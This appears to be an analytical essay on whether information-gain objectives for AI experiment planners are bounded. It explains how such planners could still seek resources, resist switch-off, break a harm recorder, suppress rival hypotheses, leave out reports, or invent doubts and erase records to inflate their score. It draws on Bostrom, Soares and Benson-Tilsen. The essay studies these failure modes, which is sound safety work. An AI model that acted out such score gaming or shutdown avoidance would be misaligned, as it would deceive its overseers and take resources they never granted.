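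The beliefs of a planner that chooses its own experiments can also keep swinging between hypotheses, even when no two fit equally well. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that a misspecified learner's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that fit best given how often it has taken each action. The best-fitting hypothesis can therefore depend on which experiments the planner has run.

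Suppose the laboratory has two tests, each for a different by-product. The by-product in test 1 should appear 2% of the time if the target is A and 50% of the time if it is B. For test 2, the figures are 50% for A and 2% for B. The drug actually blocks a third enzyme, and each by-product appears half the time. When A is more probable, a greedy planner chooses test 1, which has the higher expected information gain because a positive result would be strong evidence for B. A positive result multiplies the odds for B by 25, while a negative result only about doubles the odds for A. B therefore soon becomes more probable, and the planner switches to test 2, which makes A more probable again. This cycle never ends, and the sum of the divergences grows in proportion to the number of tests.

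The table compares how fast information accumulates in four of these cases. The coin figures are the average sum of the divergences, and the others are the expected total information gain.

| Case | 100 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice between two enzymes, reliable test | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Binding strength, with errors as wide as the prior | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits | 10 bits |
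| Fair coin, agent allows only 25% or 75% | 5 bits | 62 bits | 630 bits |
| Target that switches with 10% probability each day | 47 bits | 4,690 bits | 469,000 bits |

### Finite ceilings that are out of reach

Some ceilings are finite but so high that they make little practical difference. Suppose the laboratory wants to know which of 20,000 genes interact with each other, which means checking about 200 million pairs. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of interacting, the prior entropy is about 16 million bits. A laboratory that runs 1,000 yes-or-no tests a day gains at most 1,000 bits a day, so it needs at least 44 years to finish, or a little over four with ten times the capacity. Until then, doubling the number of tests can double the information gained, so the planner has almost as much use for extra capacity as it would with no ceiling.

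Broader questions have higher bounds on total information gain. The mentor paper assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. According to the paper, this requires a huge hypothesis space, and the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Even if the entropy over descriptions of the entire world is finite, it could be far larger than the 16 million bits of the gene map.

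Total information gain can also stay below its ceiling because no available experiment distinguishes some of the hypotheses. The philosopher Gordon Belot gives the example of someone who watches coin tosses to learn whether the coin's two-thirds bias is towards heads or tails, and whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If the six combinations are equally likely, the prior entropy is 2.58 bits. Infinitely many tosses would provide the one bit needed to determine the direction of the bias, but no information about the type of coin.

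The *attainable* bound is the entropy over groups of hypotheses that make the same predictions for every available experiment, and the *nominal* bound is the entropy over the individual hypotheses. Belot's example has two groups of three, so the attainable bound is 1 bit and the nominal bound is 2.58 bits. A planner that has tossed the coin many times can gain almost no more information from tossing it, but a set of scales would let it gain another 1.58 bits.

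*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes a more troubling pair of hypotheses that no ordinary experiment can separate. Under one theory, a signal shows whether harm has occurred, and under the other, it shows whether harm has been recorded. As long as the recording process works, both theories make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. The observations favour the second theory only if the recorder fails. An experiment planner scored on telling the two theories apart could therefore get the missing information only from a broken recorder, and breaking the recorder would count as an informative experiment.

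## Why would an agent close to the bound still want more resources?

A planner that has to check 200 million gene pairs can use more laboratories because it is years away from its ceiling. The drug question has a ceiling of only one bit, and eight runs of the imperfect test bring the expected total to within 0.01 bits of that ceiling. According to the *certainty argument*, even a planner this close to its ceiling can use more laboratories, computing power, protection and running time, because each would let it become slightly more certain.

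### The certainty argument

The argument accepts that the bound is finite and adds four premises.

1. However many experiments the planner has run, some further experiment would lower its expected remaining uncertainty.
2. More resources would let the planner run such an experiment in addition to those it can already run.
3. The planner chooses the plan with the highest expected total information gain.
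4. Nothing in its objective counts against getting or using resources.

So the planner prefers a plan that gets it more resources, however many it already has. The bound forces successive gains to shrink, but none of the premises depends on their size.

The imperfect drug test satisfies premise 1 as long as its errors are independent. Premise 1 fails if every repeat uses the same contaminated batch of cells.

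Premise 2 also fails if one laboratory could run a test every day forever, with no risk of interruption, and the objective ignores delay. The laboratory's total information gain would approach the full bit with or without a second laboratory, so the second would add nothing. Premise 2 therefore holds only if there is a deadline, a preference for early results or a chance that something will stop the work. Real laboratories usually have all three.

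### After eight tests

Suppose the planner has run the imperfect test eight times and every result points to enzyme A. About 0.0000006 bits of uncertainty remain. The campaign ends tomorrow, the planner's own laboratory is fully booked, and someone offers it a second laboratory for free.

On average, a ninth test removes about a tenth of the remaining entropy, although it has a 10% chance of disagreeing with the first eight, which would raise the entropy about eightfold. The table shows the planner's expected gain from this and other offers, in millionths of a bit.

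| Offer | Expected gain (millionths of a bit) |
|---|---|
| One more test | 0.06 |
| Eight more tests | 0.47 |
| Unlimited further tests | 0.62 |
| Protection against a one-in-a-million chance of losing all the records | 1.00 |

The last row assumes that the score depends on what the planner knows at the end and that it has no time to repeat lost work. Losing the records would lower its score by almost a whole bit, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of losing them raises its expected score by about a millionth of a bit, which is more than all possible further tests could add. As a planner nears its ceiling, it has less to gain from further tests and more to lose, so protecting what it knows can become the better use of resources.

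Staying switched on has value for the same reason. If someone switches the planner off before the ninth test, its expected total falls by 0.06 millionths of a bit, so a plan that avoids the switch-off scores higher by that amount.

### Why a tiny gain is enough

The planner has no standard by which a gain is too small to pursue, even a gain of 0.06 millionths of a bit. If plan P has a higher expected score than plan Q, it still does after the designers multiply or divide every score by a billion. The planner therefore makes the same choices whether its designers count in bits or in billionths of a bit.

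A gain is small only relative to something else in the objective, and under premise 4 the objective contains nothing else. A human researcher would stop after eight tests because she has other aims and could spend the ninth day on another question or at home. Without those aims, the one-bit ceiling would not make her stop.

By the same reasoning, a bound on an agent's score makes little difference when no risk is involved. Suppose one agent scores 1 − e^(−x) for x units of steel, which is bounded, and another scores x, which is not. Both scores rise with x, so the agents make the same choice between guaranteed amounts of steel. Their choices can differ only when the amounts are uncertain.

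These comparisons assume exact arithmetic. An ordinary program stores numbers to about 16 significant digits. If it calculates its total as one bit minus the remaining entropy, the result rounds to exactly 1 after 19 tests that agree, and further tests appear worthless. A program that stores the remaining entropy instead would still show gains long after that. Rounding can therefore satiate a planner, but the stopping point depends on how the program stores its progress, not on the bound.

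### Paperclips, a conjecture and a cauldron

Bostrom (2012) gives the classic example of a limited goal with this problem in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and to correct any mistake. Each further check brings much less benefit than the last, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for the tests, unless another action has a higher expected utility. This assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

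The benefit of each further inspection falls. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance the batch has a fault, and each independent inspection misses a fault one time in a thousand. After one clean inspection the chance of a fault is about one in 100,000, and after two it is about one in 100 million. A third inspection would almost certainly catch any remaining fault, so it raises the expected score by about one hundred-millionth.

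The paperclip agent values an inspection only because it can act on the result. Bostrom notes that the usual formal models assume knowledge is not valuable for its own sake, and that in these models an agent gets no value from information that it knows will never affect its decisions. An agent that maximises information gain does value knowledge for its own sake, so it has a reason to keep testing even when the results can't change anything it does.

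Suppose the drug laboratory scored one point for naming the right enzyme at the end and nothing otherwise. After eight results in favour of A, one contrary result would still leave A far ahead, so a single extra test could not change the answer and would not raise the expected score. Nine extra tests could change the answer only if all nine pointed to B, and they would raise the probability of a right answer by about eight in a billion. A planner scored on information gain, by contrast, expects the next test to raise its score.

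*Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, uses a version with ten paperclips. It lists this example and Minsky's machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis under "infrastructure profusion", a failure in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense.

The Riemann machine takes resources because it has not yet succeeded, whereas Bostrom's agent takes them after it has almost certainly succeeded. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short article on the scenario, the machine uses up the whole solar system and exterminates humanity in the process. It may be far from its one-bit bound when it starts taking resources. It has not found a proof, does not know how long the search will take, and could search faster with more computers.

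Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true depends on the rules of mathematics, not on laboratory results, so the machine is uncertain only because it has not done enough computing. A valid proof would settle the question. The machine could still use spare computers afterwards to check for errors if it gave some probability to a mistake in the proof or in its own hardware.

The third example is a simple physical task from *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, borrows the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. He supposes that Mickey programs the broom to score 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and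 to choose actions with a high expected score.

In Soares's example, Mickey's broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns no reward. But if the broom assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full and has spare resources, it looks for ways to raise that probability. It fetches more pails in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares concludes that maximising the *expected* score makes a bounded task open-ended. The score also leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods.

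The expected score in the cauldron case is a probability and the expected total information gain is a number of bits, but both behave the same way near their maximum. Soares's broom and Bostrom's agent quickly become almost certain to succeed, but each can still use leftover resources to reduce the remaining doubt.

### When uncertainty reaches zero

The certainty argument fails when the planner's uncertainty can reach exactly zero, as it can with the perfectly reliable drug test. Suppose the drug blocks one of eight equally likely enzymes, numbered 0 to 7, so the prior entropy is three bits. The laboratory has three error-free yes-or-no tests, each of which reveals a different binary digit of the enzyme's number. The first test leaves four candidates, the second two and the third one.

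After the third test the entropy is zero, so every further experiment has an expected gain of zero. A second laboratory, more computing power, better protection for the instruments or another year of operation would add nothing. Premise 1 of the certainty argument is false, and the objective is satiable after three tests.

If the planner has reagents for only two tests, getting the missing reagents would let it gain one more bit, so it has as strong a reason to get them as any planner with one bit to gain. Exact satiation limits how many resources the planner can use, but doesn't reduce its interest in getting them before it reaches that limit.

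Even a tiny error rate removes the stopping point. If each test gives the wrong answer one time in a million, three tests leave about 0.00006 bits of uncertainty. Repeating them reduces that uncertainty but never to zero, so the planner always has a use for more tests.

Whether the planner keeps testing depends on the error rate in its model, not on the instruments' actual error rate. A planner that assumes perfect tests stops after three even if the instruments are faulty, while one that assumes an error rate of one in a million keeps testing even if they are perfect.

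The planner that assumes perfect tests can stop with a wrong answer and never find its mistake. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence, so if a faulty test rules out the true enzyme, no later test can bring it back. If a repeated test contradicts the first, that result has a probability of zero under the model, and Bayes' rule then requires a division by zero.

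### Can doubt reopen the question?

Suppose designers want a planner that can notice a broken instrument. They add a 1% chance of a breakdown to its model and assume that a broken instrument gives random readings. The planner is still scored only on identifying the enzyme. It runs the three tests, and the readings point to enzyme 5.

Any set of three readings is equally likely from a working instrument and a broken one, so the probability of a breakdown stays at 1%. Enzyme 5 now has a probability of 99.1%, and the other seven share the rest. The remaining uncertainty is 0.097 bits. If the planner repeats all three tests and gets the same readings, the uncertainty falls to about 0.016 bits, because a broken instrument would rarely give the same three readings twice. The uncertainty never falls to zero, so the planner again has a use for further tests.

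Which resources are useful to the planner depends on the kind of doubt it has. If a broken instrument gives the same wrong reading every time, the planner learns nothing by repeating the tests. A second instrument of a different design could reveal the fault, so the planner has a use for that instrument but not for more reagents for the first one.

An agent may also want more resources to protect its records. A memory fault may have changed a stored result, so a planner whose model includes such faults has a reason to keep extra copies and compare them. With enough copies, the chance of an undetected error becomes very small, but each additional copy still lowers it.

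Doubt about reasoning is harder to model. An ordinary Bayesian program calculates a posterior and uses it to score plans. It has no variable for the possibility that the calculation went wrong, so it does not check its arithmetic. If all the plans score equally, it has no reason to continue. Doubt about its own calculations would affect its choices only if someone built that doubt into the model.

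A doubt that no available experiment can reduce leaves some entropy but gives the planner no use for resources, as with the type of coin in Belot's example. The possibility that all the planner's observations are an illusion might be one such doubt.

A capable, general-purpose experimenter would probably have doubts it could reduce, because instruments sometimes fail and an experimenter whose model excluded failure would make worse decisions. A knowledge-seeking agent that considers all computable environments has to consider many in which an instrument works until some date and then gives misleading results. Exact satiation is therefore easiest in a narrow program that has a short list of hypotheses and uses tests its designers have declared perfect.

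### A satiated planner is indifferent

After its three perfect tests, the planner gives every available plan the same score of three bits, whether the plan is to stop, run the tests again, or buy the building next door. It is therefore indifferent between taking more resources and leaving them alone.

When several plans are equally good, an agent's behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties. Many programs take the first of the equal options. If "order more reagents" comes before "stop", the agent keeps ordering reagents even though they are worthless to it. If the program chooses at random, and 40 of 100 equally good plans involve taking more equipment, the agent has a 40% chance of taking more equipment.

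Processes that the planner started earlier may also keep running. If it set up an automatic monthly order while it still needed reagents, cancelling the order would add nothing to its score. The planner would not resist being switched off, since that would not lower its score, but it would not switch itself off or help anyone else do so.

Soares describes a related problem with a shutdown button. One proposal adjusts the broom's score so that the broom expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript, the broom then has no reason to tamper with the button. But it also has no reason to preserve the button, so it would approve a software update that deleted the button's code, or build helpers that ignored it.

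### What Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove

A formal model distinguishes a nearly certain planner from a completely certain one. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) aimed to express Omohundro's claim about resources mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks a strategy that maximizes this sum.

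The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives all of that region's states the same value. An action is *null* if it produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that may need some resources to start but causes no net loss of resources, and that produces something new along the way. The paper's example is a solar panel, which takes energy to make and later returns it. The agent's plan for the other regions must leave unused the resources that the cheap lunch needs.

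Under their first theorem, if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best strategies, then at least one best strategy takes new resources from that region. Taking them doesn't lower the agent's score, so the objective doesn't rule it out.

The second theorem shows when the agent must take resources from the region. Let u be the highest total the agent can reach without them. If a cheap lunch there would supply what the agent needs for a strategy that scores more than u, then every best strategy takes resources from the region, because any strategy that takes none scores at most u.

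The model has no probabilities, but it can represent the drug laboratory if the laboratory's state is the number of tests run and the value of that state is the expected total information gain from that many tests. Suppose the laboratory has reagents for eight tests, and a neighbour's warehouse, to which the planner is indifferent, holds enough for eight more. Using the warehouse's reagents would raise the expected gain from u = 0.992 bits to 0.9999 bits. If the planner can collect them without any lasting loss of resources, then by the second theorem every best strategy empties the warehouse.

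With three perfect tests and eight enzymes, u is already three bits, the most any strategy can score. The first theorem applies, but the second does not. Some of the best strategies empty the warehouse, and others leave it alone.

The third theorem relaxes the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region's state. If that state can change the score by at most Δ, the agent still takes the resources whenever they raise the rest of its score by more than Δ. In the warehouse example the gain is about 0.008 bits, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the planner takes the reagents if it valued an untouched warehouse at 0.01 bits.

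Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a toy world in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is a weighted count of the 1s. If one region has zero weight and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has cells, the agent burns all or all but one of that region's cells. It does this even though the finite number of cells puts a ceiling on its score.

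Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult, and that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. The results depend mostly on the model's premises. The model assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy, which no real program does in a complicated world, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can't show when a more limited agent would begin to behave this way. It also treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on, so it represents self-preservation only crudely.

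### Does a reason to take resources settle what the planner does?

The certainty argument is a special case of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, reviews objections to the thesis. Ben Goertzel objects that we should ask whether the subgoals would serve the goals that future systems actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow evaluated the subgoals one by one and found that some are plausibly convergent and others are not. Bales and colleagues point out that his negative results assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires.

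These objections are weaker against the certainty argument, which does not depend on what most goals are like. The planner's goal is known, and anyone can check whether a further test would raise its score. Bales and colleagues recommend that arguments about power-seeking pay more attention to particular kinds of goals.

A more serious objection is that an agent can have a reason to do something but more reason to do something else. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one, so the fact that the expensive ticket would work is not enough reason to buy it. Similarly, a planner with a month left would run tests rather than start building a laboratory that takes a year to finish.

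Arbital replies that the objection works against specific means and is much weaker against general ones. It is easy to think of something better than a particular laboratory, but hard to believe that the best available plan acquires no resources of any kind. People often pass up useful things because they care about something else more, but premise 4 rules this out for the planner in this argument.

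An agent can also seek resources without craving them. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, remarking that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because it prevents trouble with their other goals. A planner that ordered more reagents would likewise do so as a step in the plan with the highest score.

The planner's options make the largest difference. Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources, or without the technology to turn them into something useful, may often find them not worth acquiring. The same can be true of an agent whose rivals are equally powerful or have already taken the available resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise find that their agent trades with others as long as it gains more by trading than by taking resources by force.

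Bostrom expects acquiring resources to take less effort as technology advances. In his example, an agent that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space could still use resources from elsewhere to defend that volume better and to run computers that work out how best to use what is inside. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch would get it the resources of many star systems, so expansion could be worthwhile even if each additional resource benefited it very little. Placing less weight on the distant future would not necessarily stop it, because the effort of later expansion would also come in the distant future.

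The physicist Frank Tipler has predicted, by contrast, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that even with more energy elsewhere, an agent indifferent to the places where people live would also take resources from the Earth, unless it lost more by doing so than it gained. For a planner with less than a millionth of a bit left to learn, a small loss could be enough, but its objective would have to include that loss.

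A program that can only choose the dose and temperature of the next test cannot acquire anything, even if a second laboratory would be very valuable. Being able to send emails and place orders as well would give it many more plans to compare. Bostrom warns that a very capable agent may find ways to get what it needs that people would not readily think of, so its designers could underestimate how many options it has.

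## What happens if the set of hypotheses can grow?

Every planner so far has worked from a list of hypotheses written before the first experiment. Scientists rarely keep to such a list. If the drug turns out to block an enzyme that nobody had thought of, someone has to add that hypothesis. The proof that total information gain can't exceed the prior entropy applies only to a list that doesn't change.

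### Why scientists need hypotheses they didn't start with

After London's cholera outbreak of 1849, the physician William Farr found that deaths fell sharply with height above the Thames. Doctors then thought noxious air caused disease, so he concluded that vapours gathered in low places. In fact, the low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have come up with the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

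An experiment planner scored on telling ten kinds of vapour apart would do no better. Its beliefs would settle on the vapour that best fitted the deaths, and it would come close to its maximum score without considering the water. This is common, because researchers seldom know that one of their hypotheses describes the real process exactly, as *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) remarks.

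In economics, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models a decision-maker whose set of possibilities expands. Some of its examples involve new outcomes, such as the discovery of a new continent, which Columbus could not have listed among the possible results of his voyage. Others involve new actions, such as Fermi's nuclear chain reaction, a new way to produce electricity and explosions. Still others involve new links between actions and outcomes. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

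For an experiment planner, a new action is a new experiment. Unlike a new hypothesis, it can't change the ceiling on the planner's total information gain, but it may help the planner get closer to that ceiling, as a set of scales would with Belot's coin.

### Why Bayes' rule can't add a hypothesis

A hypothesis that isn't on the list has probability zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Karni and Vierø point out that under this rule the set of possibilities can only shrink as information arrives. Philosophers call this the *problem of new theories*.

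Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. If she began with even odds, Bayes' rule makes "careless" more than three million times as probable as "careful".

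But even a careless kitchen would give five positives out of five only about 0.03% of the time. So she thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If she gives all three explanations equal priors, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. She reaches this conclusion without testing another dish, by reinterpreting the old results under a new explanation, and Bayes' rule has no step for adding one.

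### Leaving room for something else

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for a *catch-all* hypothesis, "none of the above". John Earman later described new theories as being "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking part of its probability and leaving the probabilities of the older theories unchanged.

Wenmackers and Romeijn report Earman's worry that, with shaving off, each new theory would get less probability than the last, until one had too little to compete. He also thought that shaving off described scientific revolutions poorly, because the new theory in a revolution is radically different from the old ones.

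It's also hard to say how large the reserve should be. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. Shimony thought it best not to give it a number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. In one version of their *open-minded Bayesianism*, the catch-all has a symbol in place of a number. In the other, the scientist leaves it out and calculates every probability on the supposition that the truth is among the current hypotheses. They recommend this second, simpler version for ordinary work, and a switch to the version with the symbol whenever a new theory arrives. They accept that, in the simpler version, she can use the probabilities to decide what to believe only on that supposition.

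de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all against these objections. She imagines someone guessing whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems, who has never heard of short stories. On her *refinement view*, the possibilities don't expand when this person learns about short stories. The person becomes able to distinguish possibilities that were there all along.

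### Keeping the old odds

Most proposals for adding a hypothesis preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities. Suppose the laboratory thinks that enzyme 5 is twice as probable as enzyme 6, and someone then suggests enzyme 9. Both old probabilities must fall to make room, but under *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø defend, enzyme 5 stays twice as probable as enzyme 6. Open-minded Bayesianism also preserves the old ratios, as does a procedure that Lindley called "extending the conversation", which *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes for statistical models.

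Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule fails when the new idea bears on the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after she told you she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two were planning your surprise party. You had not thought of that possibility, and it makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship. The rule forbids this plainly reasonable change.

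Defenders could say that you first become aware of the party, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that there seems to be nothing to learn from at the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the process into revising the set of possibilities and then extending one's beliefs to it, and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule for extending beliefs.

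Adding hypotheses after seeing the data creates a further problem. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will come to predict as well as that hypothesis does. The paper offers a repaired version that keeps a form of the guarantee. The danger is that new hypotheses can be tailored to old data. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the hypothesis that exactly this sequence had to occur gives the observed tosses 1,024 times the probability that the true hypothesis does. Later tosses will probably refute it, but by then someone may have proposed another.

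### What 1,024 new hypotheses do to the ceiling

Suppose the laboratory has almost finished deciding between its eight enzymes. Enzyme 5 has nearly all the probability, and almost none of the original three bits of uncertainty remain. A scientist then adds 1,024 new hypotheses, for example about pairs of other proteins that the drug might affect together. The laboratory gives the new hypotheses 10% of the probability, shared equally, and keeps the ratios among the old ones, so enzyme 5 falls to about 90%.

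The uncertainty about whether the truth is on the old list or the new one is the entropy of a 90–10 split, or 0.469 bits. There is also a 10% chance that the laboratory will have to pick one of 1,024 hypotheses, which takes ten bits and so adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is therefore about 1.47 bits, although nobody has run an experiment.

In general, if the old list has H bits of entropy left, and M equally likely new hypotheses receive a share s of the probability, the entropy changes by

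h(s) + s (log₂ M − H) bits,

where h(s) is the entropy of a split between s and 1 − s. A share of 1% would have added only 0.18 bits in the example. A million new hypotheses with a 10% share would have added about 2.5. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the ratios among the old hypotheses but does not determine s or M, so it leaves the size of the increase open.

The increase in entropy also depends little on how good the new idea is. When the food inspector thought of contaminated strips, her favoured explanation changed completely, but her entropy rose by only about 0.004 bits because the new hypothesis immediately became almost certain. Adding the 1,024 hypotheses leaves enzyme 5 as the most probable explanation but raises entropy by about 350 times as much.

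### Three ways of keeping score

The philosophers and economists above wrote about how beliefs should change, not how to score an experimenter. The comparison that follows, including the incentives, is an inference from the proof of the bound, and none of them claims it.

Designers have at least three ways to score a campaign whose list grows:

- *Original-space scoring* counts only what the planner learns about the hypotheses it started with.
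- *Fresh scoring* starts again after each expansion, with the new entropy as the new prior entropy, and adds up the gains.
- *Full-space scoring* treats the campaign as if the list had held every hypothesis from the start.

The table gives the highest possible expected total information gain, in bits, for a campaign that starts with eight enzymes. Each new batch has 1,024 hypotheses and receives 10% of the probability when it arrives, and the planner settles each question before the next batch arrives.

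| Scoring | No new batch | One new batch | Ten new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-space | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fresh | 3 | 4.47 | 17.7 |
| Full-space | 3 | 4.17 | 10.6 |

Under fresh scoring, the total has no finite bound if batches keep coming, since each one adds another 1.47 bits. Under full-space scoring, the total is 4.17 bits, the prior entropy of a single list of 1,032 hypotheses. This is 0.3 bits lower than under fresh scoring because the early experiments count for less. Fresh scoring gives them the full three bits, but if there was always a 10% chance that the truth was not among the eight enzymes, separating those enzymes was worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits.

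Full-space scoring gives a finite bound only if the prior over the complete list of hypotheses has finite entropy. A universal prior over all programs has infinite entropy. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent uses full-space scoring, since its set of possible worlds never has to grow. Any other experimenter would have to list hypotheses that no one has thought of yet.

A catch-all doesn't solve this by itself. If the laboratory starts with eight equally likely enzymes and a 10% catch-all, its prior entropy is 3.17 bits. Later splitting the catch-all evenly into 1,024 named hypotheses adds exactly one bit, even on de Canson's view that nothing new has entered the space. The catch-all limits the total probability of the named hypotheses, but their entropy also depends on how finely someone divides it.

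The shrinking shares that Earman complains about help to bound total information gain. If each batch of 1,024 new hypotheses takes half of what remains of a 10% probability reserve, the prior entropy of the full list is about 4.37 bits, however many batches arrive. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid shrinking shares by not assigning the reserve a probability, but then no bound can be calculated.

### Inventing doubts in order to resolve them

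Under fresh scoring, a planner that has nearly settled its question can gain far more from adding a batch of new hypotheses than from running another experiment on the old ones. In the drug example, a ninth test has an expected gain of 0.06 millionths of a bit, while a batch of 1,024 new hypotheses yields 1.47 bits. If the planner can propose hypotheses, its best plan is to keep proposing them.

The planner need not believe the hypotheses it adds. Suppose the laboratory automatically assigns a total probability of 10% to any batch the planner submits, and the planner submits 1,024 proteins that it already knows these cells don't make. One cheap check of the cells rules them all out. The official entropy falls from 1.47 bits to almost zero, and the planner is credited with the difference as information gain. It can then submit another 1,024 such proteins.

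Designers could try to stop this by scoring the planner on its honest probabilities, so that a hypothesis it knows to be false gets probability zero and adds no uncertainty. But a planner can always find real uncertainty about things that don't matter. The information-seeking agent ignored the random-number generator, but if it can refine its own list of hypotheses, it can split "enzyme 5" into eight versions, one for each number the generator could show next. This adds three bits of real uncertainty, which one look at the generator removes. Repeating this a hundred times yields 300 bits of information gain.

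Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of growth. In an *expansion*, someone adds a possibility that is incompatible with the old ones, as when a filmgoer who expected a thriller or a comedy realises that the film might be a drama. In a *refinement*, someone splits the old possibilities, for example by whether the film's language is easy or difficult. Designers who guard only against expansion would not catch the trick with the generator, which uses only refinement.

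Fresh scoring also makes continued operation more valuable, even if the planner can't propose hypotheses itself. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can predict that they will become aware of more possibilities without being able to predict which ones. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision-makers who assign a probability and a value to discovering something they can't yet imagine. A planner could do the same from its records. If scientists have added a batch like the one above every month, the planner can expect another year of operation to yield about 17.6 bits. A planner with one finished question and a fixed list of hypotheses would have almost no reason to keep operating.

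### Keeping new hypotheses out

Original-space scoring has the opposite fault. It keeps the bound at three bits, but the planner gets no credit for learning that all eight of its hypotheses are wrong, and its score may fall if anyone else tries to find out.

In the two-enzyme example, the planner has eight runs of the imperfect test and an expected total information gain of 0.992 bits. The scientists suspect a third enzyme and want to use three of the runs to look for it. That leaves the planner five runs and lowers its expected total to 0.957 bits, so a plan that kept the scientists from looking would score 0.035 bits higher. With perfect tests and time to spare, the planner's score would be the same whether or not they looked.

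A planner could keep a rival hypothesis out of the set without arguing against it. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that scientists typically think of a new theory after a result that was improbable under every existing theory, as the inspector did after five positives. The planner chooses the experiments, so it could choose ones unlikely to give such results. If it also writes the reports, it could leave out any that occur.

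A new idea can lower the planner's score more when it bears on the old question. Suppose the planner is 99% sure of enzyme A, and a scientist points out that a contaminant could have produced most of the evidence. This is like the surprise party, and the probability of A might reasonably drop to 70%. The entropy over the two enzymes would then rise from 0.08 to 0.88 bits, so the remark would lower the planner's score by 0.8 bits. Reverse Bayesianism would prevent this loss by keeping the odds at 99 to 1, but here that would be a mistake.

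The designers could spare the planner this loss by adding up the gains from experiments and ignoring the rise in entropy between them. The planner would then be credited with the lost 0.8 bits a second time for running more tests, and its total could exceed one bit on a one-bit question. Original-space scoring is therefore bounded only if the score compares the final entropy with the initial entropy.

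### Forgetting and learning again

A planner can also inflate a running total of information gain without any new hypotheses, as the laboratory that lost its records every night did by accident. If a planner's score adds up the gain from each experiment, measured against its beliefs just before that experiment, the planner has a reason to lose the records on purpose. With a perfectly reliable test, it could learn which enzyme the drug blocks, erase the result, and learn it again, gaining one bit each time.

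Inventing doubts and forgetting answers work for the same reason. For any campaign,

sum of gains from experiments = entropy at the start + entropy added along the way − entropy at the end.

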